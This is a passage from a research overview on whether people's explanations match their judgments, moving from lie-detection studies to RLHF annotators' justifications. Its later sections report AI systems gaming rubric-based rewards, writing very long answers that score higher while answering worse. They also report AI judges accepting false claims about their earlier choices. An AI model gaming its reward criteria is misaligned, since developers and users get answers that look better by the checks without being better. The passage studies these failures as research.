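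Feedback probably improves readers' reasons where valid cues exist, because it can change which cues they use, and people can often report some of those cues. This conclusion combines findings from different studies, but researchers could test it directly by repeating Milička's experiment and asking both groups to explain a verdict at the start and again at the end.

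## Whether having to give reasons changes the judgment

Asking people for a reason can change the judgment the reason is supposed to explain. If someone deletes an email and is then asked why, the question can't have affected the decision. But someone who has to write down a reason before deciding may judge by that reason, even if they would otherwise have judged by something else.

Having to give reasons could make people better or worse at detecting deception, or make no difference. Suppose the three email readers from the lens model example had to name a cue for every email and then follow it.

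| Reader | Cue they name | Usual accuracy | Accuracy if they follow the named cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | Spelling | 85% | 55% |
| Reader 2 | Spelling | 55% | 55% |
| Erratic reader | Sender's address | 71% | 85% |

Reader 1 gets much worse, because a spelling mistake comes to mind more easily than a habitual glance at the address. The erratic reader improves because they stop making random exceptions. Nothing changes for Reader 2, who was already following the cue they name. Having to give a reason might also make a hasty reader slow down and check where a link goes.

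### Thinking aloud and explaining

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Those who only said what they were thinking did about as well as the silent groups (r = −0.03), while those who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

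Ericsson and Simon's model predicts this difference. People who explain themselves have to look beyond their current thoughts, for a cause for example, and what they find can affect what they do next. Thinking aloud is therefore better for observing a judgment without disturbing it, although it can still miss a hunch the person can't put into words.

We can't safely conclude that explaining helps people detect deception. Some of the benefit may come from the extra time that explaining takes. Explaining probably helps most with tasks that have steps a person can check, such as many puzzles. Tracing a link to its domain involves such steps, but deciding whether a stranger seems sincere involves very few.

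### Strawberry jam

The best-known evidence that giving reasons harms judgment comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before giving their own ratings, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Newell and Shanks report in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader) that the ratings of students who wrote about their major correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings, while the ratings of those who analysed the jams correlated 0.11.

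Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use. A student might judge a jam by its chunkiness because that is easy to describe. In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. So did students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course, apparently because this made the courses seem more alike. A long checklist of warning signs could conceivably have the same effect on someone judging emails.

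The students' jam ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, so they would have scored well on a test of self-insight, even though writing the reasons had apparently changed their opinions of the jams. The same could happen with anyone who has to explain a verdict before giving it. A close match between reasons and verdicts therefore doesn't show that the person would have judged the same way without being asked for reasons.

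The jam study has several weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have relied on whatever they could remember and describe. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to support a conclusion. Disagreeing with an expert about jam is also not a mistake in the way that trusting a phishing email is. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude doesn't prove harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed.

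Later experiments with different tasks had mixed results. In Thorsteinson and Withrow's (2009) *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, 153 students read 15 facts about each of four apartments, one of which clearly had more good features than the others. Some students then spent four minutes listing reasons for and against each apartment, while others rated the apartments immediately, thought about them or did an unrelated task. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but with about 38 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The students also knew that nobody would collect their lists, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people expect someone to read their reasons.

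Thorsteinson and Withrow also describe an experiment on a question with a right answer. Halberstadt and Levine (not the Levine who studies deception) asked people to predict the winners of college basketball games. People who analysed their reasons made worse predictions than people who relied on intuition. Both groups had been given instructions, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether analysing reasons made predictions worse or being told to trust intuition made them better.

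### Whether intuition detects lies better

If analysing reasons can make a judgment worse, people might detect lies better when they don't deliberate. Reinhard and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2013. Participants watched people describe real or invented internships, then either thought about who had lied or spent three minutes on a word puzzle. Those who did the puzzle were more accurate. In a later experiment, the puzzle group's judgments were related to five cues, four of them valid, while the deliberating group's were related to only two, neither valid.

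Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, pointed out that a third group, which judged the speakers immediately, was the only one that knew before watching that some speakers might lie. The experiment therefore couldn't separate a benefit of distraction from harm done by deliberation. They ran two new experiments with 226 people in total and told all three groups about the lies only after the videos. In the second experiment, they also had the speakers deliberately display four of the cues that Reinhard's puzzle group had seemed to use. The table shows each group's average d′.

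| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged immediately | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Did a word puzzle | −0.13 | 0.31 |
| Deliberated | −0.26 | 0.21 |

The groups did not differ significantly in either experiment. Moi and Shanks found the results about five times as probable if the puzzle had no effect as if it had one. But the alternative they tested gave much weight to large effects, so this is weaker evidence against a small benefit. People who deliberated did worst both times, though this could easily be chance. They also had to keep eight speakers in mind before giving any verdict, so they might have done better by considering each speaker in turn.

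Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, looked for knowledge that people have but can't state. In one experiment, participants saw a speaker's face too briefly to notice it, then sorted words related to lying or honesty. They responded about 4.4 milliseconds faster when the word matched what the speaker had done, a statistically significant difference. The researchers took this as a sign that people can accurately assess honesty unconsciously.

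Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalysed the data in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy in the Neurosciences* (2014) and rejected that conclusion, because such a small average difference is little help in judging any single case. If individual reaction times vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, even the best possible rule for using a 4.4-millisecond difference would be right only 51% of the time. In the actual data, Franz and von Luxburg found that no rule based on reaction times could have been right more than 54% of the time. Ten Brinke and colleagues had described 54% accuracy in people's conscious judgments as incompetence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, ten Brinke and colleagues declined an invitation to submit a rebuttal and said they hoped experts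 in methodology would take up the question.

There is no good evidence that people detect lies better by avoiding conscious thought. But the failed replications don't show that deliberation helps either, at least when people have only a short video of a stranger to think about.

### Distrust and false beliefs

Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, proposed that distrust makes people worse at detecting lies because they deliberate more, and so rely more on false beliefs about how liars behave. To create distrust without mentioning it, the researchers told some participants to squint while watching videos of liars and truth-tellers, and others to open their eyes wide. In a pilot study, people who squinted trusted faces less.

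The first experiment had 93 participants. The second had 54 and added a group that got no instruction about their eyes. The table shows how deceptive the speakers seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment and group | Rating of liars | Rating of truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| First, squinting | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| First, eyes wide | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Second, squinting | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| Second, eyes wide | 3.05 | 2.89 |
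| Second, no instruction | 3.86 | 3.63 |

In both experiments, people who squinted found truth-tellers more deceptive than liars. Participants in the second experiment explained their judgments, and the researchers counted how many false cues each person mentioned, such as averted gaze or blinking. Squinting participants mentioned 1.75 false cues on average when judging truth-tellers and 0.75 when judging liars. People who mentioned more false cues gave higher ratings of deceptiveness (r = 0.41).

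Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, replied that false beliefs could not have produced these results. Liars and truth-tellers show most of these cues about equally often, so someone who judges by one of them is guessing and will be right about half the time. Accuracy falls well below chance only when people rely on misleading cues, which truth-tellers show much more often than liars.

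The size of the effect supports Levine's objection. In the second experiment, squinting participants rated liars as more honest than truth-tellers by 2.09 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.72 between judged and actual lying. Even someone who judged entirely by one cue could get that result only if the cue had a correlation of 0.72 with honesty in those videos, and most cues to lying are far weaker.

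Stel and colleagues partly anticipated this. They pointed out that people associate hand movements with lying, although liars move their hands less, so the cue is misleading. But it is generally a weak cue, and it would need to have been exceptionally strong in these videos to explain the results.

That is possible, because the second experiment used only four videos. Levine argues that some people come across as honest or dishonest whether or not they are lying, and a small set of speakers can include awkward truth-tellers and smooth liars. This can't be the whole explanation, since the other two groups did not get things backwards. But each combination of group and type of speaker had only about nine participants, so chance may account for much of the difference.

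The stated reasons are also weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Participants gave them after their verdicts, so someone who already thought a speaker was lying may have cited a familiar sign of lying to justify the verdict. Even if we take the reasons at face value, the false cues explained less than a fifth of the effect. The researchers never measured whether squinting made people deliberate more. In the first experiment, squinting didn't even make people more suspicious overall, with average ratings of 3.71 for squinting and 3.75 for wide eyes.

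Levine expects deliberation to help people detect deception when they can compare a statement with known facts or judge whether it is plausible in context, but to make little difference when they can judge only a stranger's manner.

### Telling people which cue to use

Researchers can also choose a cue in advance and tell people to judge by nothing else. Verschuere and colleagues did this in nine studies with nearly 1,400 judges. In most of the studies, the statements came from students who had either stolen an exam or just walked around a campus. All the students claimed to be innocent. Some judges rated how truthful each statement was, using any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, usually without knowing that the study was about lying.

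In the second and third studies, which the researchers analysed together, judges free to use any cue gave true and false statements almost the same average truthfulness rating (27 and 25 on a scale from −100 to 100). Judges who rated detail gave true statements 37 and false ones 15. The same pattern appeared in a fourth study of German interview transcripts. The table shows the reported accuracy figures.

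| Study | Detail only | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 65% to 67% | 50% to 52% (any cue) |
| Sixth | 79% | None |
| Eighth | 59% | 54% (four cues, including detail) |
| Ninth | 66% | 59% (four cues, including detail) |

These percentages measure different things. For the second and third studies, the researchers averaged many judges' ratings of each statement and used one study to set the cut-off for the other. An individual judge would probably do worse. The 79% comes from four interviewers who questioned 44 students and believed anyone whose account they scored at least six out of ten for detail. That study had no comparison group, so it can't show how well these interviewers would have done without the rule.

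The eighth and ninth studies report the accuracy of individual judges, so they better indicate what one person could achieve. Judges who considered only detail did better than those who also considered three other cues. But in the ninth study, the researchers gave only the detail group a cut-off for turning ratings into verdicts, which may explain part of that group's seven-point advantage. In the eighth study, one of the extra cues, admitting to a lapse of memory, was equally common in true and false statements. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one cue will always beat several good ones that people know how to combine.

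Simplifying the judgment was not enough to make it accurate. In the seventh study, some judges rated only how much each speaker looked away, and their ratings barely distinguished liars from truth-tellers. This supports Levine's argument, since judges who attended only to an uninformative cue performed close to chance rather than far below it.

The rule's success also depends on how much true and false statements differ in detail. If the amount of detail follows a normal curve with the same spread for both, the highest possible accuracy from detail alone is the share of a standard normal curve below d/2, where d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

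| Statements | Difference in detail (d) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of earlier research, from Hartwig and Bond's correlation | 0.41 | 58% |
| German transcripts, fourth study | 0.96 | 68% |
| Videos, seventh study | 1.71 | 80% |

Some of Verschuere's material was therefore unusually favourable to the rule. All the liars were also following instructions, had little to lose and described recent events that an honest person could easily recount in detail. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible, and that other cues may work better for other kinds of deception, such as fake news.

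### A rule in advance and a reason afterwards

Even with these limits, the experiments show that making people use a particular reason can improve their accuracy. This is compatible with the weak results for reasons people volunteer, such as those Izotovas and colleagues collected. Someone who says afterwards that a story lacked detail may have applied that standard to one story and ignored it in the next, or thought of it only when asked. People following Verschuere's rule have to apply it to every story, and the researchers already have evidence that the cue is valid.

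People can assess a valid cue correctly and still not use it well. Verschuere and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants rated statements on 11 cues before deciding whether each was true. They correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, but their verdicts were no better than chance. A participant who explained a verdict by saying that the statement lacked detail might well have been right about the detail, but this would have been a poor reason to trust the verdict. Asking participants to consider more cues would probably not have helped, since they had already noticed the one that mattered. An employer who wants staff to use a valid cue therefore has to tell them how to base the verdict on it, as does an AI company that gives annotators fixed criteria.

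## Annotators' explanations as a training signal

According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), AI developers who collect human judgments of AI answers often let annotators, especially experts, decide how to judge them, and expect a model to learn the relevant factors from the annotators' choices. Some developers also ask annotators to explain each choice, and may then train a model on the explanations.

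### How choices and explanations train a model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Annotators rank different answers to the same prompt. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. A reward model learns from the results to score any answer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher.

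The reward model usually predicts choices with the same kind of formula that Morris and colleagues used for homes, so only the difference between the two answers' scores matters. If the scores are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of choosing each answer, and if one answer scores 2 points higher, the annotator has an 88% chance of choosing it. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

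This formula has no term for the annotator's reasons. If an annotator prefers a short, polite, accurate answer to a long, curt, inaccurate one, the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered, and the reward model may learn to reward brevity, politeness or accuracy.

An explanation could settle this, and developers can use one in several ways. They can train a model to write the explanation before it picks an answer. They can ask annotators to highlight the words that made an answer worse, so that training penalises only those words. They can collect critiques and train a model to revise its answers to address them. Or they can turn explanations into a list of written criteria, called a rubric, and have an AI judge score answers against it.

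The case for learning from explanations in these ways rests on four premises:

- The explanation names a cue that the annotator used.
- The cue is valid, so it distinguishes good or honest answers from bad or misleading ones.
- The explanation adds information to the label, which records only the annotator's verdict.
- The cue stays valid when a developer trains a model to satisfy it.

Most of the evidence comes from annotators who chose the better of two answers or rated how harmful something was. They were not specifically trying to catch a deceptive AI, though honesty is part of what makes an answer good.

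### Explaining an answer they had rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiment to test whether annotators know what they chose and why. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used training dataset. After half of their choices, they were shown one answer on a new page, told they had selected it, and asked to justify their choice. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

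Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so Wu counts the other 91% as unnoticed. Justifications for the unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. The page then displayed a rival answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

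| What the justification contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% figure overstates how often people invented reasons for an answer they had rejected. They clearly did so in 42 cases, but in 69 others their reasons still fitted the answer they had chosen. Some of those 69 justifications may well have been accurate, given by people who barely looked at the new page.

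Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the participant wrote that this was the wrong answer. Someone who noticed the swap but assumed the website had a fault and carried on would count as blind to it. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

Poor memory may explain much of the rest. The page showed only one answer, so participants could not compare it with the other, and the selection rules allowed the two answers to share most of their wording. Participants also agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They probably had little reason to prefer either answer in many pairs, which would make their choices easy to forget. As Wu acknowledges, professional annotation platforms often keep both answers on screen.

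Participants made their choices before the swap, so the experiment gives no evidence that the original labels were wrong. To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop that could easily be missed in a routine check. Reversing about 16% of labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. These results don't show that choice blindness damages reward models, because an annotator can miss a swap and still have given the right label.

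Part of the smaller gap is also expected, because a reward model should learn smaller score differences from less reliable labels. If people prefer one answer 90% of the time, reversing 16% of the labels reduces the apparent preference to 77%. The corresponding gap in scores falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the same answer still scores higher.

The 42 clear inventions are the more worrying result for a developer who trains on explanations. In each of those cases, the explanation praises the answer that the label ranks lower. The developer could not detect the problem from the explanation's length or the time it took.

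Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and Wu ran a parallel test on fifteen of them. Each model chose between the answers in 200 pairs and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases and the other six in 4% to 33%. The comparison with people is unfair, because the models could reread both answers and their own earlier reply in the conversation.

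In a further test, the models first gave their choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, and three other models also did significantly worse. Six continued to reject nearly every false claim. The models changed their choice far more often when Wu described it correctly but urged them to reconsider, with the median model switching in 91% of cases. All fifteen models are older than today's strongest, but the results are a reason not to treat an AI judge's explanation as independent of how someone asks for it.

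### Judgments that do not stay the same

An explanation can describe a stable habit only if the annotator has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the AI returned the greeting. Another rated the harm of two equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

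Such extremes were not typical. When equivalent prompts were worded differently, 71% of the pairs of harm ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% by more than 30. Even so, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. The difference may partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything as 100 will be very consistent whether or not they read the prompts carefully.

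The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by probable cause. They attributed 25 to annotators having no real opinion and 14 to annotators forming an opinion on the spot. They based this distinction largely on the content of the exchange, so an annotator who changed their rating of a greeting was counted as having no opinion, while one who changed their rating of a controversial question was usually counted as forming one. This sorting is reasonable, but it can't establish what the annotators were thinking.

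In a smaller test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The difference is plausible, but 75 comparisons are too few to confirm it. An annotator who switches answers may have explained both choices accurately, but a developer who treats either explanation as a lasting rule will mispredict the other choice.

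In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) compared people's stated criteria with their choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight listed features such as years on the waiting list. They made 60 choices per session for up to five sessions, and changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time on average. The 132 people who finished all five sessions then rated and ranked how much each feature had influenced them.

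People who chose most consistently gave ratings that differed most from the weights estimated from their choices. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people relied on few features but reported using more. This resembles the older finding that judges overstate minor cues, but the questionnaire may have exaggerated the mismatch. Suppose someone relied entirely on one feature, rated its influence 3 out of 3, and rated each of the other seven 1. The researchers converted ratings to shares, so the main feature would get only 30%. The rankings avoid this problem, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the more and less consistent groups.

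### Criteria inferred from choices

Developers can also estimate annotators' criteria without asking for them, as judgment analysis does. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) turns preference data into short lists of written principles. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a program first finds recurring differences between the two answers in each pair. A language model then describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates how strongly that difference predicts the annotators' choices, after allowing for answer length. The table shows some of the differences this method found in four datasets.

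| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Several of these would be poor cues to honesty. An answer that admits uncertainty may be the more honest one, but a reward model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to penalise it. An annotator who wrote "I chose this because it sounded sure of itself" would be accurately describing how they chose, but confidence would still be a poor criterion.

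When one answer in LMArena refused a request and the other complied, annotators overwhelmingly preferred the one that complied, though many of these requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 examples where this pattern was strongest. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without reducing its other abilities. The researchers found the problem without annotators' explanations, but they needed their own standard to judge that the preference was bad.

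The result for sustainability shows the weakness of inferring criteria from choices. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Without the examples, the result looks like a dislike of environmental concerns, even though three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. An annotator who explained that the answer was off topic would have given the developer a more useful criterion than the regression did.

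Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices, so the researchers could compare the explanations with the inferred features. On average, the two answers in a pair differed on about four features. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of these features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly selected features on which the answers did not differ. If explanations with no real connection to the differing features still match one by chance a third of the time, only about 41% of the explanations had a real connection.

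Even a real match shows only that the two answers differed on the feature, not that the feature influenced the choice. Some of the invented explanations in Wu's experiment would also match. One participant praised an answer for its clear list of steps, which it did have, but they had actually chosen the other answer, which had no such list. A better test would measure whether people who often mention a feature also give it more weight in their choices.

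That comparison would have to treat each annotator separately. Community Alignment annotators generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Someone in that minority who says "I liked that it was written in paragraphs" may be describing their own preference accurately, even though it conflicts with the average weights.

The criteria that developers find in explanations also depend on how much they let annotators write. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched its justifications for keywords, counting "accurate", for example, as a reference to correctness. It limited annotators to one or two sentences, and they wrote 215 characters on average, while those for an earlier version wrote 483. The longer justifications mentioned more criteria, but the earlier annotators had more room to mention them and did not necessarily consider more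 when choosing.

### What an explanation adds to the label

In theory, a reason can add a lot of information to a label. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape. Naming only these features implies that weight doesn't matter, which a model couldn't learn from the choice alone. But the inference fails if people leave out cues they use. If a reader says "spelling" but goes only by the sender's address, the model would wrongly learn to ignore the address.

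Early results with written explanations were discouraging. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained some models to write a justification and then pick the better of two answers. These models scored 90.0 or less on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and generally did worse than models trained on ratings or choices alone. The paper suggests that a model may learn why an answer is better more effectively from people's choices than from their explanations.

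The comparison does not isolate the value of the explanations, because the justification models also had to compare two answers in writing, while the others scored each answer separately. GPT-4o, which had not trained on these explanations, scored only 86.7 when it compared answers in writing. Training on more than one person's justification for each pair also raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, so the explanations contained useful information.

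*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports a better controlled test. About 450 people judged moral dilemmas and about 450 others chose films, each making 20 choices. After every choice, some participants saw three reasons that a model had inferred, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each reason, and another could change its strength. The researchers then tested how well the model predicted choices it had not been trained on, with and without this feedback.

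| Task and feedback | Change in accuracy from adding feedback | Preference for the summary that used feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, change strength | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The last column shows how much participants preferred a summary of their tastes that used their feedback over one based only on their choices. A positive number means they preferred the summary with feedback. People who confirmed or removed reasons for their film choices clearly preferred that summary, although their feedback did not improve predictions. The summaries used the model's original settings, while the accuracy figures in the second column use settings tuned afterwards, so people were not rating exactly the same models. Still, an annotator agreeing that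 a list of reasons "sounds like me" is poor evidence that the list will predict their choices.

In the other three conditions, people's feedback did add information beyond their choices. It helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more. For dilemmas, the researchers usually got the best predictions by giving the feedback little weight. This is good evidence for using reasons as hints when labels are scarce, but participants were editing a model's suggestions, and explanations that people write unaided may be less complete.

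Explanations might also help identify which labels to trust. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two answers and which reason they chose from a short list, such as "More Accurate". Annotators who agreed with each other had re-read the text more often, while those who disagreed had switched between the answers more often. The link between agreement and the stated reason narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). How people read may therefore be a better guide to a doubtful label than the reason they pick. But two annotators can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is right.

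### Whether style is substance

Annotators also have recognisable ways of explaining themselves. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each verdict. The annotators differed in how much they wrote and how often they used negation, quotations and words such as "might". From one verdict and its explanation, a program identified the annotator correctly 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When given averages over 50 verdicts and explanations by the same person, it was correct 96.4% of the time.

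The program could also use the verdicts as a clue, because the annotators differed in how often they gave each one. To check that the explanations themselves differed, Chen and colleagues compared the annotators' explanations of the same sentence pairs, then repeatedly shuffled the annotators' names and compared again. The differences in style were substantially larger with the real names than with the shuffled ones.

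An annotator's stable writing style could reflect a stable way of judging. The annotator who used the most words such as "might" also said most often that one sentence neither followed from nor contradicted another. This person may have demanded stronger evidence than the others before deciding that a sentence followed, or any annotator who reaches that verdict may tend to write "might" when explaining it.

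An annotator can give the same wrong reason every time, so consistent explanations may still be inaccurate. To test whether an annotator's style of explanation contains information about their judgments that their verdicts don't, researchers could predict the annotator's next verdicts from earlier verdicts alone, then add the earlier explanations and see whether the predictions improve.

The question matters in practice because Chen and colleagues trained language models to imitate particular annotators. They rewarded a model for producing the target person's explanation instead of another annotator's explanation of the same item. Such a model could become very good at sounding like someone while repeating that person's mistakes about their own judgment. A developer who used it to produce more annotations would gain many explanations without gaining better evidence of what influenced the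 annotator's judgments.

### Training a model to satisfy the criteria

A valid cue can lose its value when a developer rewards a model for displaying it. Suppose that 60% of accurate answers and 20% of inaccurate ones cite a source, and that half of all answers are accurate. An answer with a citation is then accurate 75% of the time. If training teaches the model to add a citation to every answer without making it more accurate, that figure drops to 50%. Language errors similarly lost value as a sign of phishing because attackers removed them on purpose, but ordinary training can weaken a cue without anyone intending it.

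Recent studies of training with rubrics show how this happens. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical scoring formula:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Each s is 1 if an AI judge decides that the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. If a rubric lists five equally weighted pieces of advice about a baby's fever, a short answer that covers three of them gets 60%. A rambling answer that covers all five gets 100%, even if it also gives a wrong dose, because none of the criteria concerns wrong doses.

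*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found something similar in medicine. The trained model improved on criteria about what an answer should cover, but did worse on physicians' criteria held out of training. It wrote four times as much as before training. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

Two other AI judges compared answers without a rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and the other did so in nearly all of them. But both judges chose the trained model's answers in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed about science. So training on written criteria does not always make answers worse, and the result may depend on how much the criteria leave out.

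*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. The AI judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important. A stronger judge reduces the first kind of error but can't fix a gap in the rubric. Even with strong judges, the trained model scored higher on the rubric but lost overall comparisons made without one. The omitted qualities included factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

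*Rubric Dropout* hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model never trains against exactly the same rubric twice. This makes a particular list harder to exploit, but it can't help with a criterion that nobody wrote down. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts, which at least addresses the gaps that someone finds.

These criteria did not come from annotators explaining their own choices, so the studies are indirect evidence about explanations. Criteria drawn from such explanations could easily have larger gaps, because annotators comparing two answers tend to mention what sets them apart. If both answers are accurate, annotators have no reason to mention accuracy, and a rubric built from their explanations would not reward it. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with AI-written profiles showed a related danger in selecting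 for whatever sways people.

### When a false account of motives matters

How much harm an inaccurate explanation does depends on why a developer consults annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Coyne is writing about annotators' judgments, but the distinction also helps with their explanations.

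OpenAI's InstructGPT project is one of Coyne's examples of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they considered agreement with their own judgments when choosing annotators. In this role, an annotator who cites company policy but reacts to a rude tone does little harm as long as the rude answers are also the ones that break the policy. But the annotator may miss a polite answer that breaks it, and designers who took the explanations as proof that the annotator applies the policy may not check such cases.

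Annotators' false accounts of their own motives matter least when the reasons they give are facts that others can check. Suppose an annotator rejects a medical answer because it seems unfriendly, then looks for a better reason and notices that the dose is wrong. The dose wasn't why the annotator rejected the answer, but a pharmacist can confirm the error. The developer can safely use this explanation to correct the answer, but not to predict what the annotator will reject next.

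When annotators give evidence about what people think, their motives are part of what the developer wants to know. If they object to an answer's politics but say it is badly written, the developer will improve the prose and not know why people still dislike the answer.

A representative panel's decision about whether an AI should take sides on a political question could bind the developer even if the members describe their motives inaccurately, just as a vote in parliament counts whatever the members say about it. But if the developer turns the members' explanations into a general rule, the rule may conflict with the panel's actual decisions, so the panel would need to vote on the rule itself.

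Vague instructions make it hard to tell which role an annotator has adopted. Coyne points out that an annotator told only to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may be unsure whose standard to apply. The explanation "this is harmful" could then mean that the answer breaks company policy, that it would injure someone, or that most people would object to it.

### Asking for explanations that developers can use

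Developers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the criteria before annotators start, as Verschuere and colleagues did with detail. Annotators then don't have to work out afterwards what influenced their judgments. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on separate qualities, because the designers' taste may be the right standard for style, but accuracy should be judged against the facts. Collecting separate judgments costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

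Fixed criteria suit some annotator roles but not others. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had annotators consider four predefined qualities and required them to agree with at least 80% of the developers' labels on a test before they could start. This makes sense when annotators are meant to apply the developers' judgment to more examples. If they are meant to represent the public, the same test could exclude the people whose disagreement matters.

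In the same project, at least three annotators compared each pair of reports, and the majority choice became training data. Their written justifications were used only to check quality, so the model could not learn directly from an invented reason. Developers who want to train on explanations could first collect labels and explanations separately, then compare a model trained on labels alone with one trained on both. They should test both models on new cases, because annotators may endorse explanations that don't improve predictions, as participants choosing films did. Having annotators repeat some comparisons on another day would also show whether they have a stable preference to explain.

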